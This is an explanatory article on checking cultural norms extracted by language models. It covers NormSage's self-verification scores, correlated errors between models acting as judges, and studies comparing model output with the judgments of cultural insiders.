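# Checking machine-extracted cultural norms: model self-verification and community informants

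## What has to be checked in a norm that a machine has extracted?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow because they think others follow it and expect them to. Most norms are unwritten. Ethnographers learn a community's norms by spending time in it, watching people and questioning informants, the members who tell them about its practices and rules. In the 2020s researchers began to use language models for part of this work. A model extracts norms from conversations, television scripts or forum posts and states each one in a sentence. Researchers want such collections so that AI systems can recognise acceptable behaviour in many societies. The older hand-made collections came mostly from Reddit and leaned heavily towards the United States.

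Machines can extract norms quickly. The *NORMSAGE* system (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) gathered more than 20,500 norms, about 1,250 of them specific to a culture, taking an average of 8.6 seconds per dialogue. People rated samples of the output. For the rest, the system relied on a self-check, in which a model, with no human involved, judges whether an extracted norm is correct.

One norm the system extracted is that people in India consider it polite "to always offer food and drink to guests, even if they decline". OpenAI's GPT-3 generated it using dialogue from *Outsourced*, an American comedy about a salesman whose work takes him to India. *Outsourced* supplied 123 of the roughly 140,000 turns of dialogue in the collection, and GPT-3 processed the dialogue five lines at a time. The model also drew on what it had learned about India from the internet, so the sentence alone doesn't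 show how much came from the script.

The wording could mean that a host makes an offer knowing that the guest will refuse, or that the host repeats the offer after a refusal. Fung and colleagues include an American counterpart in the same list, saying that people there more commonly just let guests decline. This supports the second reading, that hosts in India should offer food and drink even after guests decline. Many outsiders would find that plausible, but it is harder to tell whether it is true because the sentence combines several claims.

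### The claims inside one sentence

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that a norm exists only where people hold certain beliefs about each other. A shared pattern of behaviour is not enough. People brush their teeth every morning, for example, but would do so whatever their neighbours did. The opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm in terms of a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow R in S on condition that they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough of P follows R (an empirical expectation) and that enough of P expects them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the prospect of sanctions is also necessary.

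Both expectations differ from a personal normative belief, which is someone's own view of what people ought to do. In Bicchieri's example, many women may dislike wearing the veil and may not think that anyone ought to, yet each wears it because she believes that others think she should. A group can also have a norm that its behaviour doesn't show. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity among them, although a norm of reciprocity explains why they hid.

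Applied to the Indian host, these distinctions, together with questions of range, strictness and meaning, give seven claims. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Hosts do repeat the offer after a refusal | Observation of many ordinary visits |
| Personal belief | Hosts think they ought to repeat it | Private interviews about the host's own view |
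| Expectation | Hosts believe that others do it and expect it of them | Questions about other people's conduct and opinions |
| Group | The rule binds people "in India" | The same inquiries across regions, religions, classes and generations |
| Situation | The rule covers every guest on every occasion | Comparison of relatives, strangers and tradesmen, at home and at work |
| Strictness | "Always", though "polite" may mean only that the gesture is welcome | What happens to a host who stops at the first refusal |
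| Meaning | The guest's "no" is a refusal and the new offer is a courtesy | Members' accounts of particular visits, and what guests do next |

A few lines of comedy are weak evidence on every row. They are weakest on expectation, which even perfect observation of hosts would not settle. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild* (2016), calls a practice a custom when people follow it because it meets their own needs, as when they use umbrellas in the rain. If Indian hosts pressed food on guests simply because they enjoy feeding people, and would go on doing so if everyone else stopped, the practice would be a custom and the extracted norm would give the wrong reason for it. The chapter also notes that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another.

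Survey answers show that what people say they would do can differ from what they think others would consider appropriate. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) recruited 200 people online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and gave them short scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host when one would rather start while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and what people would consider appropriate. Indian and Brazilian participants allowed the preference more often in their own behaviour than in their judgments of what people would consider appropriate, while Americans and South Africans tended to do the reverse. The gaps were modest, and what participants said they would do may not match how they act. Still, a norm based on only one of the two questions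 could be different if the researcher had asked the other.

Some builders of norm collections already separate a few of the claims. *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark of American and Chinese video clips, requires a norm to be relevant to the scene, meaning that the characters exhibit it, and typical of the culture. The clip can settle whether the characters exhibit the norm, but judging whether it is typical requires other evidence. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) has a judging model compare a norm's actor, action, direction, conditions and exceptions with those of a reference norm. This would catch a dropped exception, but it assumes that the reference norm is correct and does not separate what people do from what they expect of each other.

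### The view from outside and the view from inside

Anthropologists have paid more attention to meaning, the last row of the table, than to any other row. Their vocabulary for it comes from the linguist Kenneth Pike, whose ideas *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces to the study of speech sounds. Phonetics classifies every sound that human languages use, while phonemics identifies the contrasts that matter to the speakers of one language. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the "r" in "great" differently, but English speakers hear the same word. Replacing the "r" in "rip" with an "l" changes the meaning.

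In 1954 Pike extended the idea to all behaviour. An etic description uses categories that the researcher has fixed in advance to compare cultures. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant, whether or not they are aware of them. Pike gave the example of two identical statements in Parliament, one made to advance a bill and the other to obstruct it.

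Pike and the anthropologist Marvin Harris later disagreed over which description is authoritative. Harris defined the terms by method: emic operations find out what people think, and etic operations find patterns in behaviour. He held that an etic statement needed the agreement of other scientists but not of informants. Pike replied that the scientists' categories were just the emic view of one more community. Harris's version is useful for matching evidence to claims, since an outsider can count repeated offers. Pike's objection applies when the outsider has to decide what to count. If a first "no" is how a polite guest in that community begins to accept, the guest has not declined anything. A recording would support every word of the extracted norm, but the norm would still misdescribe what host and guest think they are doing.

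Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, places this problem at the centre of ethnography, using an example from Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other as a signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both cases, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they share, without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy may make the same movement to mock the winker. Ryle called an account of the eyelid movement "thin description" and an account of what the boy is doing "thick description". Geertz argues that ethnographers must produce thick description, and that they start from second-hand material, because field notes are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what is going on. A norm extracted from *Outsourced* is even less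 direct, since a model has interpreted dialogue invented for an American comedy.

### Six outsider misreadings

An outsider misreading is an account that looks plausible to outsiders but that members of the culture would reject or correct. The seven claims and the distinction between thin and thick description suggest six kinds of misreading.

Getting the meaning wrong is like mistaking a wink for a twitch. Geertz gives an example with more serious consequences, which an informant recounted in Morocco in 1968. In 1912 robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen. He claimed compensation under a local trade pact, and the robbers' tribe agreed to give him a flock of sheep, which he brought home. The French officers knew that Cohen had been among rebels and had come back with sheep, but they misunderstood what this meant. They took him for a spy, imprisoned him and confiscated the flock.

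A norm can also have the right meaning but the wrong scope, covering too many situations or too few. Bicchieri reports that residents of Brazilian favelas punish stealing within their own group but not outside it, so "theft is forbidden" and "theft is tolerated" are both too broad. In the Indian example, the word "always" may make the norm too broad, because it turns an offer in one scene into a duty towards every visitor, including the electrician.

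Norms extracted from television are at particular risk of being attributed to the wrong group. Bicchieri notes that many characters in *The Sopranos* follow what they wrongly believe to be Italian custom, and later discover that modern Italians no longer follow it. A model that extracted Italian norms from that series would record the beliefs of fictional Americans. Country labels can lead to the same error on a larger scale. Fung and colleagues say that their system does not distinguish levels of a culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese, and uses whatever label the source gives. Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country, which suggests that a single rule for "India" will seem more clear-cut to outsiders than to many Indians.

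An outsider sometimes mistakes an ideal for a practice. Harris asked farmers in southern India about their calves, and they said that they fed and treated males and females alike, but the figures showed that male calves died much more often. Harris concluded that farmers who had no use for male draught animals, and whose religion forbade slaughter, were starving the male calves by pulling them away from their mothers. This case is hard to fit under the definition of a misreading, because the farmers had supplied the false account themselves and might well have confirmed it.

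In comedy, a joke or an exception can also be mistaken for the rule. *Citizen Khan*, another of NormSage's sources, is a sitcom about a Pakistani family in Britain. In one exchange, Mr Khan is told that a booking is impossible, so he announces that he is a community leader and demands a manager. The scene is funny because he is behaving badly, but a careless reader could extract the norm that British Pakistanis expect their leaders to jump the queue. NormSage correctly labelled the exchange as a breach of the norm that people should listen to others. The same risk applies to the script of *Outsourced*. If the joke is that the host will not take no for an answer, the ordinary rule may be much milder.

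The last kind is the missing condition, where the rule holds in general but the sentence omits the circumstance that suspends it. Norms of revenge, in Bicchieri's account, usually lapse when a death was a proven accident, and an obligation to return a gift may lapse if the gift was a bribe. The duty to offer again might lapse if the guest is fasting or ill. Scripts are poor sources for such conditions because a scene shows one set of circumstances, and a writer has no reason to list the others. Prohibitions are also hard to find in scripts because, where people obey them, the forbidden act never appears, and a reader cannot tell whether it is absent because of a taboo or because the plot didn't call for it.

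### Reliability, validity and fluent sentences

Researchers who ask people to check norms often report inter-coder reliability, which is how much people agree when they label the same material independently, usually corrected for chance agreement. A label is valid if it is true of what it describes. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since ten outsiders could all mistake a twitch for a wink.

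One of NormSage's own tests cannot distinguish an accurate norm from a familiar stereotype. Fung and colleagues took pairs of contradictory norms, hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to say which norm belonged to which culture. An answer counted as right if it matched the culture the model had originally assigned to the norm. For American and Indian norms, the annotators were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the cultures tested, agreement between annotators was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. The test therefore shows that people can recognise the Indian norms as being about India, but a stereotype would be just as recognisable. Fung and colleagues warn that some of their norms might strike people as stereotypical.

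Fluency is even weaker evidence. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it has read five lines or five thousand, and fluency doesn't show whether a second reader would have extracted the same norm from the same scene. A norm seems plausible mostly because it fits what the reader already believes, and an outsider's beliefs may be the source of the error. Geertz similarly warned ethnographers against trusting coherence, since nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". Pairing the Indian norm with its American opposite makes it look more convincing but adds no evidence about hosts in India, because the American norm came from *Fresh Off the Boat*, a sitcom about a Taiwanese family in the United States.

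## How does a model check its own norms, and why does it pass its own mistakes?

Fung and colleagues built NormSage, the system that produced the norm about Indian hosts, from prompts to GPT-3. They used one prompt to generate norms, another to check whether each norm is correct, and a third to check whether it fits the dialogue. Later systems use different models, thresholds and source material, but they follow NormSage in using one model prompt to check the output of another.

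### From five lines of dialogue to a stored norm

The system processes each five-line chunk of a transcript separately. The extraction prompt for the first five lines doesn't include the sixth, even if a character mentions an exception there or it shows that the first five were a joke.

For *Outsourced*, GPT-3 was given a plot summary from Wikipedia and asked to name each character's culture. It labelled the salesman Todd as American and his replacement Puro as Indian. The extraction prompt combines these labels with the five lines, a short description of the material and a question asking for norms. The word "India" in the guest norm may therefore come from the plot summary.

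Next comes the correctness question. GPT-3 receives the norm without the dialogue, and the prompt asks "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" The model answers yes or no and then explains why. The score uses only the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

correctness = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

The system discards norms that score below 0.7, so it keeps a norm only if "yes" is at least two and a third times as likely as "no". If GPT-3 gave the guest norm a probability of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.15 for "no", with the rest spread over other words, the score would be 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.8, and the system would keep the norm.

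Such a score is hard to interpret. Asking whether a norm is "correct" differs from asking whether it is "acceptable", and most people would find it acceptable to offer a guest food twice, whether or not hosts in India do so. A single "yes" also covers the practice, the expectation, the group and the word "always" together. The model's explanation doesn't help separate these, because the model writes it after giving the verdict. Fung and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not support its answer or match the facts.

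The grounding question brings the dialogue back. GPT-3 says whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, and the system again works from the probabilities:

grounding = (P(entail) + P(contradict)) ÷ (P(entail) + P(contradict) + P(irrelevant))

The threshold here is 0.6. Contradiction counts in the norm's favour because people can reveal a norm by breaking it, as Mr Khan did when he refused to listen. But this means opposite scenes can get the same score. If the probabilities for the guest norm were 0.70 for "entail", 0.05 for "contradict" and 0.25 for "irrelevant", the score would be 0.75. If the host in the script let the guest refuse, and the first two probabilities swapped, the score would still be 0.75.

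Grounding catches norms unrelated to the scene, but it doesn't check whether the scene is true to life. If the script of *Outsourced* misrepresented Indian hosts, the resulting norm would still match the dialogue and pass the check.

The last step removes duplicates. The system uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each norm into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then compares the new norm with each stored one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and drops the new norm if the result is above 0.95. This saves space, but it keeps whichever wording arrived first. A later scene might yield the same rule for "relatives" instead of "guests", and the filter could discard this narrower version because the two sentences are so similar.

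### How well the self-check worked

Fung and colleagues tested the correctness question on 100 norms, half of which crowd workers had labelled correct and half incorrect. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct norm scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3 reached 85.3%, while T0pp, a model one-sixteenth of its size, reached 92.0%. When the models had to answer yes or no, their accuracy was almost the same, at 81% and 82%.

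GPT-3 had written the norms, and Fung and colleagues suggest that this is why it did worse. A model may treat the content or style of its own text as a sign that the text is correct. The explanation is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it, because the two models also differed in their training and 100 norms is a small sample. A better test would have each model judge norms written by both.

The self-check still seems to have made the norms more accurate. Crowd workers rated their correctness from 1 to 5, and GPT-3's norms averaged 2.8 without a self-check and about 4 with one. The average rose to 4.6 when the extraction prompt also specified the form a norm should take. Fung and colleagues defended using GPT-3 as a checker partly because raters gave its explanations 4.2 out of 5, compared with 1.0 for T0pp's circular ones. A clear explanation makes a verdict easier to inspect, but it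 can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

All of these results depend on what crowd workers believed. For the 100-norm test, Fung and colleagues kept only norms that at least three annotators labeled the same way, which left out many of the contested cases. They asked workers to be fluent in the language of the conversation, but asked for basic familiarity with the cultures only when workers compared one culture with another. If the workers and GPT-3 had the same mistaken picture of Indian hospitality, the test would count the model's "yes" as a success.

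### What later systems changed

In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) used no dialogue because many cultures have no suitable transcripts. They combined ten social factors, including culture, place, topic and the ages and relative power of two speakers, into almost 29,000 imaginary situations. ChatGPT wrote norms for each situation and then judged whether they were correct. The threshold for "yes" was 0.85, stricter than NormSage's, and 155,929 norms from six cultures passed.

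Without a script, ChatGPT can't misread a scene, but it also has no outside evidence, because the norm and the verdict both come from what it learned in training. When native raters scored 200 of the surviving norms from each culture, correctness averaged 3.83 out of 5. British norms scored lowest, at 3.16, while Afghan norms scored 4.02, which is surprising for a model trained heavily on English text. British raters may have been harsher, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one rater or five scored each norm. Even so, a threshold of 0.85 didn't produce a set of British norms that British raters found convincing.

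*LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* (Pujari and Goldwasser, 2024) describes a system in which people had a larger role. GPT-3.5 wrote about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations for roughly 23,000 Chinese conversations, most of them from television. Annotators who knew the culture then grouped the norm descriptions under 35 broader concepts, such as respect for authority. They didn't read every description, so the system still needed an automatic filter. Pujari and Goldwasser compared two. One was a self-check, in which a model re-evaluates its earlier judgment. The other divided the work among several copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy wrote criteria from examples of good and bad output, another scored each description against them, a third tested whether the criteria were robust, and a fourth selected which descriptions to keep.

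Three annotators from the culture judged whether a sample of 726 descriptions was relevant to the conversations. Before any filtering, 81% were. The self-check raised this only to 82.2%, and it kept just 73% of the relevant descriptions. Of every 100 descriptions, 81 were relevant, and the self-check kept about 59 of them. Since those 59 made up 82.2% of what it kept, it must also have kept about 13 of the 19 irrelevant ones. It therefore discarded about 33% of the irrelevant descriptions and 27% of the relevant ones, which is only slightly better than discarding at random.

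The group of GPT-4o-mini copies did much better. It kept 91.3% of the relevant descriptions and raised the overall share to 88.4%, although about half of the irrelevant ones still got through. However, the annotators judged only grounding, meaning whether a description suited its conversation. Nobody judged whether the norm held in China.

*NORMCRAFT* starts with norm statements collected by other researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned 610 of them into short scenes in which someone follows the norm, breaks it or has not yet acted. Models from the same family were then prompted to check whether the scenes were faithful to the original statements. A smaller model was trained on these scenes to infer norms from new ones, and GPT-5.6-Luna scored its output against reference norms.

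Using another company's model as the judge reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing. Two people checked the judge on 50 scenarios and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. But like the judge, they treated the references as correct. The paper acknowledges that shared cultural assumptions can survive when one model family both writes and reviews the scenes.

| System | What writes the norms | What checks them | What the check compares them with |
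|---|---|---|---|
| NormSage (Fung and colleagues) | GPT-3, from five lines of dialogue | GPT-3 | What the model learned in training, then the dialogue |
| Multi-Cultural Norm Base (Pham and colleagues) | ChatGPT, from a list of social factors | ChatGPT | What the model learned in training |
| LLM-human pipeline (Pujari and Goldwasser) | GPT-3.5, from Chinese conversations | Several copies of GPT-4o-mini | The conversation |
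| *NORMCRAFT* | A small model trained on scenes by Claude | Claude for the scenes, GPT-5.6-Luna for the norms | Norm statements collected earlier |

### When the checker shares the mistake

A check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a model extracts 100 norms, of which 20 are misreadings. If the check passes 95% of the sound norms and 20% of the misreadings, it keeps 76 sound norms and 4 misreadings. The resulting collection has 80 norms, and 5% of them are wrong.

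Now suppose that 16 of the 20 misreadings come from a belief that the checker shares, where "belief" means only a pattern from training that makes a certain answer likely. The check passes all 16, plus 20% of the other four, or 0.8 on average. Of the 92.8 norms that pass, 16.8 are wrong, so the check has lowered the error rate only from 20% to 18%.

The people who built the collection might not notice, because they see only the share of norms that passed. That share is 80% in the first case and 93% in the second, so the worse check makes the extraction look better. Raising the threshold may not help. If the model is very confident in the shared belief, a stricter threshold will mainly remove sound norms that the model is less sure of.

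One possible remedy is to have several models vote. The table below extends the example to three models, each with the same pass rates as before, and assumes that their mistakes are independent except where they share a belief.

| Check | Misreadings passed (of 20) | Sound norms passed (of 80) | Share of survivors that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no shared belief | 4.0 | 76.0 | 5% |
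| Majority of three, no shared belief | 2.1 | 79.4 | 3% |
| One model, shared belief | 16.8 | 76.0 | 18% |
| Majority of three, shared belief | 16.4 | 79.4 | 17% |

The jury roughly halves the error rate when its jurors make independent mistakes, but it makes almost no difference when they all make the same mistake, and adding more jurors that make it wouldn't help. A jury's value therefore depends on how often real models make the same mistakes.

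Different models often make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, averaged across pairs of models. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. On the second leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a more subjective task, and found that the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated.

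Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. So a stronger checker will probably make fewer mistakes, but the extracting model may share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A self-check could fail in both ways, passing a misreading that the checker shares and rejecting a sound norm that it doesn't know.

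These were mostly exam questions. Random choice is also a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then asked which pairs among 38 models were least likely to fail together on ten benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning, mathematics or science.

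Their measure of difference relies on file compression. If two models' texts take much less space compressed together than separately, the texts share patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted for patterns that come only from character frequency. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns failed together less often, and this held on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference and joint failure was modest, at about −0.22. Choosing pairs whose answers differed more in meaning barely changed how often they failed together. Someone choosing a jury would do better to measure shared patterns than to pick one model from each company, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

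### Where an outsider's belief comes from

Models could share many errors that aren't the ones an outsider would make, but their training text is one reason to expect outsider errors. People writing about their own lives rarely name the group they belong to. Someone in Pune describing last night's dinner has no reason to begin with "in Indian culture", but a travel writer does. A model trained on both will associate the phrase mainly with the travel writer's account.

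Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* and test it on social groups in the United States. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They also prompted four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to take on an identity and answer the same questions. They then measured whether each model's answers were closer to what members said about themselves or to what outsiders imagined.

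For questions about what it is like to belong to a group, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions of opinion, such as views on immigration, the effect largely disappeared for White people but appeared for women and Generation Z. It did not appear when the task was to label or paraphrase text.

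In one answer, GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A blind person with an opinion on immigration probably has other things to discuss. The answer is an outsider's version, one that a sighted person imagining blindness might well think of first.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the group label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man". For Black men and women, this often moved the model's answers closer to those of group members, but the answers still didn't fully match. The result fits their explanation, because people's writing is more often labeled with their name than with their group. It also suggests a problem with the self-check, which usually asks about norms that begin with a group label such as "in India".

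This evidence is indirect. The models date from 2023, the groups are all American, and Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models trained in the usual way to predict online text. But newer work has similar findings. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (2026) compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes about 50 identity groups and found systematic mismatches. Studies that compare models directly with insiders on norms test this more specifically.

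### How the question changes the error

The wording of the check also affects which mistakes it lets through. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on identifying whom a norm applies to. Their benchmark has 2,348 norms that are each specific to one of 49 countries and 975 that they class as universal, such as the prohibition of torture.

In one format, the model labelled a norm as universal or specific. The main error was labelling universal norms as specific. GPT-4.1 did this for 70% of universal norms, though several other models did it for less than 1%. No model labelled more than 8% of specific norms as universal.

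In another format, the model saw one country at a time and had to judge whether the norm was specifically tied to it. Each specific norm was tested with its source country, one neighbouring country and two distant ones. The main error in this format was to say yes to a country other than the source. Llama 4 Maverick made this error for 33% of the specific norms, although it had mislabelled only about 3% of them in the first format. For universal norms, every model had an error rate below 2%.

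Liang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the dominant error. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because one format counts calling a Chinese custom universal as an error, while the other counts assigning it to a specific wrong country, such as Peru. The result still matters for NormSage and its successors, since they also check one norm against one culture at a time. A model that sorts norms well in general may still be too likely to accept that a norm belongs to whichever country the sentence names.

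A further experiment came closer to a self-check. GPT-5.5 wrote plausible statements that attributed each specific norm to a nearby country where, according to the benchmark, it didn't belong. The 21 models then judged whether each statement was accurate. Excluding one model that often refused to answer, they accepted the false statement or corrected it wrongly in 44% to 71% of cases. When the statement presented a local norm as a rule for all people, they failed in only 4% to 17% of cases. This suggests that a self-check would catch most norms stated far too broadly but would often miss a wrong country label. A model's accuracy in the first format had almost no correlation with how often it failed in this experiment.

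One objection to these figures is that neighbouring countries often share norms. The benchmark includes the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. People in Japan and Korea avoid this too, because it recalls funeral offerings. The question asks only whether people in a given country would follow the norm and people in most other cultures wouldn't, so yes is a good answer for Japan, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

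Shared norms probably explain some of the errors, but not most of them for the worst models. Llama 4 Maverick marked 24.7% of the specific norms as applying to the neighbouring country, but it also marked 21.4% as applying to at least one of the two distant countries. A few of those distant matches may be right as well, since Moroccans and Indonesians share many religious norms. Human annotators who answered the same kind of question on a sample of 100 norms made this error only 8% of the time. If shared norms were the main cause, people should have made it as often as the models, unless they knew less about which norms the countries share. For models with error rates between 3% and 10%, however, shared norms could account for much of the total.

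ScopeBench also leaves out many of the hardest cases. Liang and colleagues dropped 1,022 of their 4,345 candidate norms because too few annotators confirmed the proposed label. They looked through a sample of these and found many customs of hospitality, where a value that most societies hold takes a local form. A rule about offering food to a guest who has already declined is this kind of norm.

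## Where do models and insiders disagree about a culture?

Comparing models with each other shows that they share mistakes. Researchers have to compare models with insiders, people who have lived under the norms in question, to learn whether insiders would reject the results. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, and their results look contradictory at first. Chinese viewers changed about half of what one model wrote about Chinese television, while another model, predicting average American opinion, came closer to it than any of 555 Americans did.

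### Rewriting norms from television

*VideoNorms* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to identify norms in 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television series. Gemini wrote 511 norms for the American series, which included *Friends* and *Suits*, and 500 for the Chinese ones, which included the family sitcom *Home with Kids*. For each norm, it also described the scene, stated whether the character kept or broke the norm, and cited evidence from the words and gestures in the clip. Three Americans then checked every American item and three Chinese people checked every Chinese one, correcting whatever they thought was wrong. All six had always lived in their own country.

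The American annotators changed 18–26% of the entries, depending on the series, and the Chinese annotators changed 42–53%. The researchers took this as a warning against fully automatic extraction for cultures under-represented in training data. They may be right, but the gap has several possible causes. Gemini may have known less about Chinese norms, it may have understood the Chinese clips less well, or the Chinese annotators may have edited more freely. The rates for particular entries help distinguish these causes.

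| Entry | American edits | Chinese edits |
|---|---|---|
| End time of the event | 3% | 12% |
| Description of the scene | 5% | 57% |
| Wording of the norm | 17% | 58% |
| Whether the character kept or broke the norm | 14% | 26% |
| Evidence from what the characters said | 23% | 65% |

The Chinese annotators changed the norms and the scene descriptions at almost the same rate. If Gemini's main weakness were its knowledge of Chinese norms, they should have changed the norms much more often, since a scene description covers fairly plain matters such as the setting and the characters' relative rank. So either Gemini misunderstood many of the clips or the annotators had a heavier editing style. With three annotators per country, one person who rewrote every description would produce a rate of 33% even if the others changed nothing.

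The label for whether a norm was kept or broken is better evidence, because it has only two values and annotators can't change it just for style. The Chinese annotators reversed it about twice as often as the Americans did, so Gemini probably was worse on the Chinese clips. But the difference looks closer to twofold than to the elevenfold gap in scene descriptions. Even twofold may be too high, because an annotator who rewrites a norm sometimes has to reverse the label to match.

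Insiders also disagreed with each other. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, and for 41% of the Chinese items no two agreed. This could mean that there was often no single Chinese view for Gemini to get wrong, but the figures also partly reflect edit rates, because annotators who leave Gemini's wording alone automatically agree. If each American annotator independently left the wording alone 83% of the time, all three would do so for 57% of the items. For the Chinese annotators, who left it alone 42% of the time, the same calculation gives 7%. Both results are fairly close to the reported agreement. Much of the American agreement may therefore come from three people accepting the same machine-written sentence. Some of the Chinese disagreement may come from annotators who rejected a sentence for the same reason but wrote different replacements.

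The design also hides some errors. Annotators saw Gemini's version before forming their own, which probably made them more willing to accept it. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people to write norms from scratch, but a clip can illustrate so many norms that the answers rarely matched and the work took too long. The edit rates therefore include norms that Gemini stated wrongly but not those it missed.

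### Which errors a model judge misses

*JuICE* (2026), designed by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, tests whether a model can catch cultural mistakes itself, which an edit rate doesn't show. It distinguishes thin errors, such as wrong facts a reader could look up, from thick errors, which concern connotation, fit, scope or missing context. A text with thick errors can be factually plausible and still seem wrong to anyone who lives in the place it describes.

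Three models wrote 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice about everyday life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two other models independently marked the errors in each text. The researchers kept an error only if every native speaker who reviewed it agreed, but the native speakers accepted most of the errors the models had marked. The final collection has 7,470 errors, and 44 native speakers took part.

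The researchers then prompted ten models to act as judges and find these errors. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that match a confirmed error, and recall is the share of confirmed errors that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. These scores probably overstate its ability, because models had found many of the confirmed errors, and the two models that found them belong to the same families as the two best judges. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge's recall was above 0.48. The best F1 on these errors was 0.26, but this is harder to interpret, because a judge seems to lose precision whenever it correctly flags an error that only the models had found.

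Recall depended heavily on the kind of error. The ranges below are for the six best judges.

| Kind of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | The Indonesian word for soybeans in place of soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
| Wrong fact | A degree that the named university doesn't offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong scope | Modest dress in Indonesia "only required at religious sites" | 0.28–0.47 |
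| Wrong connotation | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | 0.25–0.55 |
| Missing context | A soda, with no mention of beer, in a Seoul sports bar during a big match | 0.19–0.31 |

In the jasmine example, a story with a Javanese setting called the scent "typically a harbinger of peace". Many outsiders would find this detail pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate a sudden smell of jasmine with funerals and the presence of spirits, so the sentence makes an eerie scene soothing. The sentence about modest dress states a norm outright but gets its scope wrong, since Indonesians generally expect modest clothes at markets, malls and formal events too.

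Asking judges to mark errors may be an unfair test for missing context, because an absent detail has no words to mark. A second experiment largely avoided this problem by giving the judge the full text and asking whether one sentence in it contained any cultural or linguistic error. This is close to NormSage's yes-or-no question. The best F1 rose only to 0.57, and the leading judges still caught only 10–31% of the sentences with missing context.

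The published scores also imply that about 18% of the sentences contained an error. Using Claude Opus 4.7 as a filter and discarding every sentence it flagged would leave a collection in which about 15% still did, because Claude missed three quarters of the faulty sentences, though it was usually right when it flagged one. Filtering with Gemini 3.1 Pro would reduce the figure to about 10%, but nearly two in five of the sentences it discarded would be sound. A rejection by either model is fairly good evidence that a sentence contains an error, but an approval is much weaker evidence that it is sound.

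#### Looking the answers up

Checking the texts against outside sources worked worse than asking a judge directly. The researchers had a model split the texts into factual claims about each country, such as the claim that paratha is a common breakfast in Bangladesh, and compare each claim with Wikipedia or web search results. They treated every unsupported claim as an error. This method had an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with web search.

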